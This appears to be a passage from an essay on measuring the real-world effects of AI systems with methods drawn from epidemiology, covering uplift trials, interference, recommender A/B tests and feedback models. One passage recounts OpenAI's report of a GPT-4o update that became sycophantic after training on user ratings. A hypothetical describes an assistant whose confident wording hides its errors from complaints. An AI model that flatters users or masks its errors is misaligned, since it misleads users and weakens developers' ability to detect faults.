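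The newest method brings back randomisation by giving everybody AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse the trial. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The fixed task stops people from choosing work that suits the model. But the result is the gain from one model over another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also doesn't separate the effect of the newer model's abilities from the effect of any changes in how people worked with it.

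### Replaying prompts on another model

An experiment with image generators shows one way to separate those two parts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which version they had. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 people and measures how similar each generated image was to its target.

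People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
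|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | reference | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

With the old prompts, DALL-E 3 raised similarity by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to users adapting their prompts to the new model.

How the gain is split between the model and the adapted prompts depends on which is changed first. On DALL-E 2, the adapted prompts were better by only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who changed the prompts first and the model second would attribute 12% of the gain to adaptation and 88% to the model. The calculations for both orders are correct, because the extra detail in the prompts helps only if the model can use it. To measure the feedback effect after an upgrade, the evaluator should compare old and new prompts on the upgraded model, as Jahani and colleagues did.

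The estimate of "about half" is also rough. The p-value for the adaptation effect is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of approximately 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation could account for anything from a small part of the gain to most of it. Automatic rewriting was a poor substitute for users' own adaptation. It removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, apparently because GPT-4 added details that were not in the target image.

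Adaptation can also reduce the gain from a better model. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of the result as

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx),

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts in. Each unit of effort costs k, and users choose the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. Suppose s is 1, k is 0.1 and an upgrade raises θ from 0.5 to 1. If users kept up their old effort of 3.2, quality would rise from 0.80 to 0.96. But the formula predicts that they will reduce their effort to 2.3, so quality rises only to 0.90. (The paper states that effort rises with capability, but in its formula this is true only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k.) Vaccinated people who resume their old contacts give up part of the vaccine's protection in the same way. In the experiment, a large bonus encouraged people to keep trying, so users may well relax more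 in ordinary work.

Replay worked well here because the model had no memory, so each prompt was self-contained. But a programmer's third message to an agent depends on the agent's reply to the second, and may make no sense after a different reply. Replay also keeps the task fixed, so it doesn't capture people taking on new kinds of work. Jahani and colleagues studied a single upgrade over less than half an hour, and they leave open how the gain would divide for text or programming.

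### Exposure changes the people who remain

Epidemiologists also work with an unexposed group that shrinks. As a disease spreads, people with many contacts tend to catch it first, so those still susceptible late in a wave tend to have few contacts. Their risk is a poor guide to the risk everyone else faced. Similarly, developers who are still willing to work without AI in 2026 are probably those who gain least from it.

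Unlike a susceptible person, who has never had the disease, a developer who does one task without AI has probably used it for months. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers are now slower without AI than they were before it existed. In its example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If the same task takes five hours with AI, a trial that takes AI away will find a 75% reduction in time, although introducing AI reduced it by only 37.5%. This error makes AI look more helpful, while withheld tasks make it look less helpful, so METR's estimates are a lower limit only on the effect of taking AI away from people who now depend on it.

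Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes timing only people who work with AI today and comparing their times with estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken before AI. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 per new model. This avoids the problems of people refusing to work without AI or losing the skills to do so, but nobody can go back to check the estimates, and the tasks will gradually stop resembling the work people do.

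How users adapt is therefore an outcome to measure and model in its own right, as contact rates are in an epidemic. An evaluator could record which tasks people attempt, how they write prompts, how many agents they run and how well they still work without AI. The timing of these measurements matters because data from the first week with a new model are likely to contain little information about how people will work after six months, just as early death counts contained little information about how people would react to deaths.

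### Keeping a valid comparison

A trial can start by recording which tasks developers withhold from it. Suppose developers list 100 equally long tasks and withhold 30, and AI reduces the time on the other 70 by 4%. If the reduction on the withheld tasks could be anything from zero to 90%, the overall reduction is between 3% and 30%. That range is wide, but the evaluator could not calculate it without counting the withheld tasks. The evaluator could then narrow it by choosing a few withheld tasks at random and paying developers much more to accept random assignment on those. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay for similar reasons. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

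Another approach is to ask people what payment they would accept to give up AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests making such questions more realistic by actually removing access for a month with some probability. Researchers could ask developers for the lowest payment they would accept, then draw a random offer for each developer and remove AI from those whose offer meets their price. Among developers who named the same price, chance alone would decide who lost access, so the trial would estimate the effect of withdrawing AI at each price up to the highest offer. Researchers could count the developers who wanted more than that, but could not estimate the effect on them.

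A *randomised encouragement* design encourages a random group to use AI, without requiring anyone to stop using it. Suppose 60% of a company's developers use an AI agent, and the company offers training to a random half of them, which raises use in that half to 80%. If that half completes 3% more work than the other, the estimated effect of the agent on those whom the training persuaded to use it is 0.03/0.20, or 15%. This assumes that the training affects developers' work only by getting them to use the agent, and that it discourages nobody from using it. The estimate does not apply to enthusiasts who would have used the agent anyway, the people METR had most trouble keeping. The effect also becomes harder to estimate as more people use AI. If training raises use only from 90% to 95%, the company needs about 16 times as many developers for the same precision.

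With *staggered access*, everyone gets the system eventually, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at other firms over the same period. The firms chose their own dates, so the method assumes that without AI their work would have followed parallel trends. A company that assigned start dates to its teams at random would not need that assumption.

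Adaptation can still bias the comparison. Suppose a firm's output rises by 10% when it adopts AI, while output at a firm that adopted a year earlier rises by 4% because its staff are still learning to use the tools. Comparing the two firms would give an effect of only 6%. Firms that have not yet adopted AI are a better comparison, but none remain once the last firm adopts it. Staggered access can therefore measure adaptation only over the time between the first and last start dates, so a company that wants to know the effect after a year must keep some teams waiting for a year.

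Chen and Stratton found that AI made coding more productive, but firms' output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A comparison between firms includes this extra work for reviewers, but one between developers in the same firm can miss it, because a developer without AI may spend the day reviewing code that a colleague produced with it.

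## Trials in which one person's treatment affects another

Vaccine trials have the same problem as comparisons between developers in one firm. A vaccinated person is less likely to catch a disease and pass it on, so unvaccinated neighbours are safer too. If a trial vaccinates half of a town and compares the two halves, both benefit from the slower spread, so the comparison doesn't measure that benefit. This effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome is called *interference*.

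### Randomising towns, then people

In *Toward Causal Inference with Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) proposed randomising twice. Researchers first randomly assign whole groups, such as towns, to high or low treatment coverage. Within each town, they then randomly choose whom to treat, up to the assigned coverage. This lets them compare untreated people in high-coverage towns with those in low-coverage towns, which a trial in one town does not allow.

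Let μ(1, c) be the share of treated people who fall ill when coverage is c, μ(0, c) the share of untreated people who do, and μ(c) the share of everybody. For a low coverage L and a high coverage H, the four effects, in a simplified version of the notation in *Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators of Vaccine Effects Accommodating Partial Interference and Censoring* (2019), are

```
direct effect at H = μ(0, H) − μ(1, H)
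indirect effect    = μ(0, L) − μ(0, H)
total effect       = μ(0, L) − μ(1, H)
overall effect     = μ(L) − μ(H)
```

The direct effect is the benefit of being treated in a town whose coverage stays the same. The indirect effect is what untreated people gain when the town's coverage rises. The total effect is the combined benefit to someone who goes from being untreated at low coverage to being treated at high coverage. The overall effect compares whole towns. A health department needs the overall effect to decide how much vaccine to buy.

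Here is an invented example:

| Coverage | Treated people who fall ill | Untreated people who fall ill | Everyone who falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 20% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 8% | 12% | 9.2% |

The direct effect at high coverage is 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points, the indirect effect is 20 − 12 = 8 points, and the total effect is their sum, 12 points. The overall effect is 17.6 − 9.2 = 8.4 points.

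A trial confined to a town with 70% coverage would find only the direct effect of 4 points. An official who multiplied this by the extra 40% of people to be vaccinated would expect raising coverage from 30% to 70% to spare 1.6% of the population, but it actually spares 8.4%. The direct effect also depends on coverage, and is 8 points in the 30% town, where there is more disease to be protected from.

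*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) retells a hypothetical trial that Hudgens and Halloran based on real cholera data to illustrate the method. The trial compared 50% vaccine coverage with 30% in five groups of people. Per 1,000 people a year, the direct effect at 50% was 1.30 cases, the indirect effect 2.81 and the total 4.11, so about two thirds of a vaccinated person's gain came from other people's vaccinations. The overall effect was 2.37. With only five groups, none of these estimates can be very precise.

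The method assumes *partial interference*, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that randomised villages to a dosage and then households within them. It also assumes that a person's outcome may depend on the share of treated households in the village, but not on which households are treated. This is a simplification, since a treated sister next door probably matters more than a treated stranger.

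How common such trials are depends on the field. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe them as widely used to study spillovers, and apply their tests to a cash-transfer experiment. For vaccines, *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* calls them rarely conducted or justified. Presumably few health departments are willing to deliberately keep a town's vaccination coverage at a low level such as 30%.

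*Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows that the direct effect can indicate harm even when a vaccine protects people and makes them less infectious. Suppose researchers vaccinate exactly one person in each two-person household. The risk of infection from outside is 10% for the unvaccinated and 9% for the vaccinated, vaccinated people never pass the disease on, and an infected unvaccinated person infects a vaccinated housemate 45% of the time. The unvaccinated then have a total risk of 10%, while the vaccinated have a total risk of about 13% because their housemates can infect them. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the vaccine look harmful, although it helps both. In a large town this problem nearly disappears, since one person's vaccination hardly changes the mix of people that anyone meets.

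### Whether AI breaks the same assumption

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI violates the usual assumptions of a trial in two ways. The first is interference, where one person's use of a system can change what their peers see because algorithms build shared feeds from everybody's behaviour. From research on air pollution, they borrow the distinction between *personal* exposure, such as asking a chatbot for health advice, and *ambient* exposure, such as waiting in an emergency department where an algorithm sets the order. Somebody who has never used a chatbot can still have a lot of ambient exposure, and so may not belong in an unexposed comparison group.

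The argument is sound, but it does not establish how large the interference is. The paper's data come from a survey of 1,163 American adults about how they use AI, which did not measure health outcomes. The size of the interference probably differs a lot between systems. A recommender that retrains on everyone's clicks lets one user's behaviour affect what others see within days. A chatbot's answer to one person doesn't depend on another person's conversation unless the company trains on that conversation, so in the short run most of the interference has to come from people influencing one another.

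*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial designed to detect that route. The trial gives a chatbot to a random half of the patients who book appointments with "exposed" physicians, and to none of the patients of "unexposed" physicians. In Hudgens and Halloran's terms, each physician's patients are a group, with 50% or 0% coverage. Comparing patients of the same physicians with and without the chatbot gives its direct effect. Comparing patients without the chatbot between exposed and unexposed physicians gives the indirect effect, which could arise if doctors who keep meeting well-prepared patients start to explain more to all their patients. A trial with only the first comparison would miss this indirect effect. The design still assumes that exposed physicians don't pass new habits on to unexposed colleagues.

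Parikh and colleagues also claim that there is no single treatment, because a generative system adapts to each user. That would make "daily use of a chatbot" a different intervention for every person. This seems a less serious problem for a trial than interference. Doctors also adjust doses to their patients, and a trial of access to a doctor can still measure the average effect of access on patients like those in the trial.

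A published average effect can become misleading when the mix of versions changes. Imagine a chatbot that lowers a depression score by 2 points in the 70% of users it steers towards other people, and raises it by 3 points in the 30% it encourages to stay in and chat. The average effect is a fall of 0.5 points. If an update makes the split even, the average becomes a rise of 0.5 points, and the published estimate has the wrong sign. Parikh and colleagues also raise this problem, and warn that the chatbot may change between measurements. Recording which version each person used, and how it behaved towards them, would help more than abandoning the average effect.

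When a system learns during the trial, the two claims are no longer separate. The version of a recommender that a user gets depends on its training data, which depend on the treatments assigned to other users.

### Two recommenders that learn from each other

Online platforms usually test a new recommender with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives each user the old version or the new one. The platform wants to know the overall effect of going from 0% to 100% coverage, which means launching the new version for everybody, but a test with half the users in each group estimates the direct effect at 50% coverage.

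*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a user finishes the video and the predicted time they will spend on it. The new version being tested puts more weight on time, so it recommends more long videos. Both versions take their predictions from models trained on the pooled records of all users, which now contain more long videos. This shifts the predictions, so users who still have the old version get different recommendations as well.

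Holtz, Brennan and Pouget-Abadie (2023) named the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *A Study of "Symbiosis Bias" in A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In an expanded version of the study, they looked for it in a large commercial recommender, using an experiment that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the untreated countries, engagement with recent content tended to rise more where users' tastes overlapped more with those of users in treated countries. In the treated countries, the overlap made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if data from treated users had influenced recommendations in untreated countries. But it is a before-and-after correlation between countries, and the paper says it falls short of rigorous evidence.

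In the paper's model of the bias, a user's outcome is the recommender's own quality plus the value of the data it learned from. Suppose the old recommender recommends many unfamiliar items, and a full set of its data adds 3 points to the take-up rate of any recommender trained on it. The new one recommends only known favourites, so a full set of its data adds only 1 point. When both are trained on the same data, the new one does 1 point better. After a full launch, the platform gains that point but loses 2 points because the new data are less useful, so take-up falls by 1 point.

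An ordinary A/B test measures a gain of 1 point. Both recommenders train on the same pool of data, so the value of that data cancels out of the comparison. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a half-vaccinated town likewise misses the benefit of slower disease spread, because both groups share it.

### When the test picks the wrong winner

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when sharing data between two algorithms reverses which one appears better in a trial. In their running example, a platform recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A *greedy* algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. If the best company gets a poor first rating, the greedy algorithm may never try it again. Its *regret*, the satisfaction lost compared with always choosing the best company,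 therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers. The regret of a well-tuned algorithm that sometimes tries other companies grows only with the logarithm of that number.

When the greedy and experimenting algorithms share data, the greedy one learns from the other's experiments without having to run its own. Li and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs, while the experimenting algorithm still loses reward by experimenting. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do far worse alone. The test does pick the better algorithm when the other is worse because it experiments too much.

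They also propose a check for platforms to run while gradually increasing the new version's share of users. If the platform's overall results get worse as more users receive the apparent winner, the trial has probably picked the worse version. In the example with the two recommenders, the new one leads by 1 point at every stage, but raising its share from 50% to 90% lowers average take-up by 0.4 points. The check takes weeks, and a change of season in that time could hide such a fall or cause a similar one.

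The error can go the other way. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, both at the games platform Roblox, write the bias at a treatment share ρ as

Bias(ρ) = (difference measured at share ρ) − (effect of full launch),

and argue that small tests usually favour the incumbent, because it has shaped most of the data and most of the content. When Roblox redesigned its thumbnails, tests before the launch showed no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement. One likely reason is that creators had redrawn their thumbnails to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do for a small test. Changes to the ranking algorithm also looked better after launch than before it. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and don't say how they separated the launch from everything else that changed at the time, so these cases are suggestive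 at best. They don't contradict Li and colleagues, since a new version can lose from a small test if it depends on creators adapting to it and gain if it lives off the old version's data.

### Separate data and whole countries

One remedy is to train each recommender only on data from its own users. Another is to randomise clusters of users with similar tastes, so that most of the data relevant to a user come from people with the same recommender. Holtz and colleagues give formulas for the error of each design. If each recommender's data are equally useful to both recommenders, and half the users are in each group, the errors are b for shared data, b/2 for separate data and qb for clusters. Here b is the value of the old recommender's data minus the value of the new one's, and q is the share of learning that crosses between clusters. The table uses the example's b of 2 points and a q of 20%.

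| Design | Estimated effect on take-up |
|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.0 |
| Separate data | 0.0 |
| Clusters | −0.6 |
| Effect of full launch | −1.0 |

Keeping the recommenders' data separate removes only half of the error, because each recommender learns from half as many users as it would after a launch. Assigning users by cluster removes more of the error whenever less than half of the learning crosses between clusters.

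A more elaborate design splits the catalogue too, so that each group of users sees only its own share of the items. This matters when measuring effects on the items themselves, such as how many new videos find an audience, because otherwise a video that became popular with one group would also be popular in the other group's data. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) matches the share of items to the share of users, for example by letting 5% of users explore 5% of the items, so that each item gets about as much attention as it would after a full launch. *Online Matching* (2023) divided tens of millions of new videos into ten slices and assigned one slice to 6% of user traffic. User engagement fell by 0.05% as a result.

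Holtz and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated a recommender's take-up rate nearly tenfold. All three alternatives reduced the error in the comparisons the paper highlights, where splitting users and catalogue together worked best and clustering worst. In the study's first draft, clustering removed the bias completely and separate data produced an error in the opposite direction, but that draft grouped users by their true preferences, which no platform knows. The ranking of the designs evidently depends on the algorithms under test and on how well the clusters match people's tastes, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the ranking from either simulation.

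Separating the data leaves each model with less to learn from, a trade-off that *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) also notes. Li and colleagues add that a platform would have to train and store separate neural networks for each of the many tests it runs at once, which Zheng and Zhao call potentially "prohibitively expensive". Using clusters makes the estimates less precise. As a rough rule, Holtz and colleagues expect the margin of error to grow by a factor of the square root of the number of users per cluster, which is tenfold for clusters of 100. That is close to the worst case, in which everyone in a cluster behaves alike. If only 1% of the variation in behaviour lies between clusters, the margin for clusters of 100 grows by about 40%.

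Si's alternative keeps the pooled data but weights each record. A model estimates how likely each record is to have come from the new version's users. If half of all users have the new version and 80% of records of a certain kind come from them, each such record counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times when training the new version and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times when training the old one. With correct weights, each version trains on the mix of data that its own users produce. Si tested this only in simulations.

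*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder filter in a live advertising system, where a model chooses an ad and bids for the space to show it. The new model first handled all the traffic for two days, which gave a reference version free of interference. The old and new models then shared the traffic for two days, and after that five versions of the new model ran side by side for three days.

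| Version of the new model | Cost per click | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interference-free reference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Trained on shared records | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Trained on its own records only | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Shared records, filtered by bid | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Shared records, filtered by bid and ad | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The bid filter, which dropped the old model's records wherever the new model would have bid less, came closest to the reference. Separate records did hardly better than shared ones. But the data cover one advertiser for a few days, and the reference's interval overlaps all the others, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, by contrast, separate records cut the distortion by a factor of eight. Checking a filter against the reference also requires giving the new model all the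 traffic first, which is close to launching it before deciding whether to.

Before doing any of this, a platform might want to know whether interference is large enough to matter. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes a way to find out at the rental site Airbnb. The method randomly divides clusters of listings between two pricing experiments, one that randomises single listings and one that randomises whole clusters. The difference between the two results measures the interference bias that clustering removes.

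### What randomising groups leaves unanswered

None of these designs needs a theory of behaviour. If vaccinated people in the 70% towns go out more, the 8.4 points already include the effect, without anyone having to model how much more they go out. The models fitted to Santiago's deaths each had to assume how behaviour affected transmission, whereas a trial with two levels of coverage measures the outcome after people have responded.

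For the same reason, the four effects don't isolate the feedback effect. The 8-point indirect effect includes the infections that vaccinated people didn't pass on, minus any that occurred because unvaccinated people felt safe and stopped being careful. In a test of recommenders, the gap between the measured difference and the effect of a full launch reflects both the exchange of training data and changes in what creators make and users look for. Separating these components requires measuring behaviour, for example with a survey of contacts, or holding it constant. A placebo holds behaviour constant within a town, because people who don't know whether they got the vaccine can't become less careful in response to it.

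The estimates also apply only to the coverage levels the trial tested. In the invented example, each extra 10 points of coverage lowered treated people's risk by 1 point, so extrapolating in a straight line gives them a 5% risk at full coverage. If the disease cannot sustain itself above 80% coverage, their actual risk would be close to zero. Testing more levels requires more groups, and a platform planning a full launch can include 100% coverage as an arm only if it has separate markets available.

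Spillovers between groups shrink the measured effects. If commuting between towns lowers the risk of untreated people in the 30% towns from 20% to 18% and raises it in the 70% towns from 12% to 13%, the indirect effect appears to be 5 points instead of 8. Larger groups have less spillover between them, but there are fewer of them. On a social network, there may be no suitable groups. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that a two-stage trial may not be feasible if each person is affected by their nearest contacts, because those sets of contacts overlap. The untreated countries in the recommender experiment suggest that much the same problem arises among users of a global platform.

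Slow changes are the hardest to capture. Parikh and colleagues compare short AI experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* counts newly discovered content after seven days and again after three months, but creators may take longer than three months to change what they make, and steerability may also take longer to show. But a longer trial gives interference more time to spread between groups, and people in the untreated groups may start using similar systems elsewhere. A platform could keep coverage low in some countries for a year, but it would update the recommender many times during that year. The trial would then measure the average effect of a series of systems, most of them no longer in use.

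## Building a coupled model to evaluate a deployed AI system

If the evaluator has data on both the system's output and people's behaviour, a coupled model can isolate the feedback effect, which a trial that varies coverage between towns or markets can't do. Even a simple measure, such as the share of answers that users complain about, is hard to interpret without both kinds of data.

### Complaints that fall from 10% to 6%

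Suppose users of an AI assistant complained about 10% of its answers in January and 6% in June. If people complain only about wrong answers,

complaint rate = error rate × reporting rate.

In January, experts checked a random sample of answers and found errors in 20%, so users were reporting half of the errors. The June figure could mean that errors fell to 12% and users still reported half of them, that errors stayed at 20% and users reported only 30% of them, or that errors fell to 15% and users reported 40% of them. More complaint data wouldn't rule out any of these explanations, but a second audit of randomly chosen answers would. If it finds errors in 20% of the June answers, the assistant is no more accurate and users have become less likely to report errors.

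The audit has to be large enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 12%. With 400 answers, a finding of 20% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which rules out 12%. With 100 answers, the margin is about eight points, so the range extends down to about 12%.

An error rate can also stay the same while the questions people ask change. If the company runs the January questions through the June version and finds errors in only 12% of the answers, the assistant has improved and its users are now asking harder questions.

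Public records of AI incidents have the same problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a use causes harm. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 estimate probably comes from three composite reports, one of which used a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single disclosure can therefore raise the estimate by thousands without any change in how chatbots behave.

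### The three equations

To adapt an epidemic model to an AI system, an evaluator can replace the disease state with the measured outcome, and protective behaviour with reliance, checking or reporting. The model also needs a third equation, because developers update the system in response to what its users do. In general form, the equations are

```
outcome:    Y(t)   = f(θ(t), B(t), X(t)) + noise
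behaviour:  B(t+1) = g(B(t), Y(t), θ(t), X(t))
system:     θ(t+1) = h(θ(t), Y(t), B(t), C(t))
```

Here Y is the measured outcome in period t, B is users' behaviour, θ is the version of the system, X represents outside events, and C represents the developer's other reasons for changing the system, such as cost. In the complaints example, Y is the complaint rate, and B includes both the reporting rate and the kinds of question people ask. The function f multiplies errors by the reporting rate, g might lower the reporting rate when nobody answers complaints, and h describes what the company does with the complaints it gets.

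Suppose the company has two candidates for its next version and releases whichever draws fewer complaints. The first makes errors in 15% of its answers and users report half of those errors, so 7.5% of answers draw complaints. The second makes errors in 20%, but its wording is so confident that users report only 30% of them, so 6% draw complaints and the company releases this less accurate version. If it keeps choosing this way, the share of errors that users report will tend to fall with each update, and anyone using a model without the third equation would attribute the fall to the users.

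OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real update that went wrong in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began a full rollback.

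To estimate the feedback effect, the evaluator runs the fitted equations twice, once as they are and once with B held at the level it would have under the alternative. The evaluator must also decide whether the system can change in the second run. If users had gone on reporting half of all errors, the company would have had more complaints to learn from and might have built a better June version. Keeping the versions the company released gives the effect of June behaviour on the June outcome. Letting h determine new versions adds the effect of the lost complaints on the assistant.

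### Fitting and testing the model

The evaluator should specify the comparison scenario before fitting the model. Suppose the June audit had found errors in 15% of answers, which implies that users reported 40% of the errors. If users had still reported errors at the January rate, they would have complained about 7.5% of answers. The feedback effect is therefore −1.5 points, and better answers account for the other 2.5 points of the fall in complaints. A comparison with an assistant that had received no updates since January would measure a different effect and give a different estimate.

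The next step is to log outputs and user behaviour separately. For each answer, the company needs to keep the question, the text of the answer and the version of the system that produced it. It also needs to record whether the user opened a source, edited the text, asked again or complained. A single score such as "successful sessions" mixes the two, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The evaluator then fits the model with and without feedback. If the reporting rate is fixed at 50%, the complaints imply that errors fell to 12%. If the reporting rate can vary, the error rate can't be determined without the audit results. Before collecting real data, the evaluator can run a recovery test, which checks whether the model recovers the known error rate from simulated complaints and audits of the size the company can afford. The test will fail if it uses complaints alone, however long the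 series.

The evaluator should also generate data with one response rule and fit another, as Pant and colleagues did with their behaviour-free model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) provides a generator that might help. It produces artificial data streams in which the cause of each change is known.

The next step is to try rival response functions. Reporting might fall because users get tired of it, nobody answers their complaints, or they trust the assistant more and check it less. All three explanations could produce the same decline from 50% to 30%, just as rival models fit the same data on deaths in Santiago, but they predict different outcomes if the company started answering every complaint.

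More data will not correct a response function of the wrong form. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, split the error of a fitted response model into a part from limited data, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and a part from the wrong form, which stays however large the sample is. In their example, a prediction θ between 0 and 1 affects a coin's chance of heads. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.2θ², and the evaluator fits a straight line fixed at 0.5 when θ = 0. Even with unlimited data spread evenly over θ, the line gives 85% at θ = 1, but the true chance is 90%.

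Lin and Zrnic still favour using a response model, because methods that assume no particular form for the response can need far more data. For a system with ten parameters, halving the sampling error in their bound takes about four times as much data with a response model, compared with about 2,000 times as much for the equivalent reduction with a method that lacks one. Their approach requires the developer to deploy randomly chosen versions of the system, and few companies would allow more than small variations.

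Forecasts should extend beyond the data used for fitting and, if possible, across a model update. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* shows why an update is the harder test. Suppose each one-point change in a prediction moves the outcome by 0.4 points, and the new version's predictions typically differ from the old version's by 10 points. A forecaster who ignores this feedback could look perfect between updates but will typically be wrong by 4 points after the update, even with unlimited data from the old version.

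Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes to a platform's rules as natural experiments, but updates often overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to keep answers short. Each affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Comparing one month with the next would have measured the combined effects of the changes, not the effect of each one.

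A small randomised change can supply cleaner variation, but some changes can't separate the error rate from the share of errors that users report. Suppose the company makes the complaint button more prominent for a random 5% of users, and their complaint rate rises from 6% to 9%. The share of errors they report has risen by half, but it could have gone from 30% to 45% with an error rate of 20%, or from 50% to 75% with an error rate of 12%. Paying a random group to check and rate every answer would reveal more, because if they report every error, their complaint rate equals the error rate. If users influence one another, the company should randomise groups of users as well as individuals, as in a two-stage trial.

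Finally, the evaluator should report the range of estimates. If the audit of 400 answers puts the June error rate between 16% and 24%, the reporting rate is between 25% and 38%. If we take the January reporting rate as exactly 50%, the feedback effect on complaints is between −2 and −6 percentage points. If different response functions fit equally well, the evaluator should give an estimate for each.

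### Separating feedback from outside change

Users also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The data can change because the population ages, or because high-risk scores lead to follow-up care that prevents readmissions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the second kind of change, which the model causes, performative drift and notes that both kinds can occur in one system.

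Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both into the distribution map:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t.

D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the deployed model, P_t is the part that changes over time for reasons outside the model, and α_t is P_t's share of the total.

Suppose α is 0.5, so half of an assistant's users respond to the version they get. With the old version, 40% of this half accept answers without checking them, and with the new one, 60% do. In the other half, checking depends only on deadlines, and 20% don't check in May and 50% don't in June. The table shows the share of all users who don't check.

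| Version | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 45% |
| New | 40% | 55% |

If the company replaces the old version at the end of May, it sees a rise from 30% to 55%. The new version causes 10 of those 25 points, and the deadlines cause the other 15. If the company instead gives each version to a random half of its users in June, the deadlines affect both halves equally and the difference between them is 10 points. One of Lee and Zrnic's algorithms similarly deploys two slightly different models to two halves of the population in the same period.

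The comparison does not determine α. A difference of 10 points could mean that half of the users respond by 20 points or that all of them respond by 10. Lee and Zrnic take α as given and offer no method for estimating it. A company deciding whether to keep the new version needs only the 10-point difference, but it would need α to forecast the effect in a market where more people respond. In their formula, D(θ) also does not depend on earlier versions, so it leaves out habits that users picked up from them.

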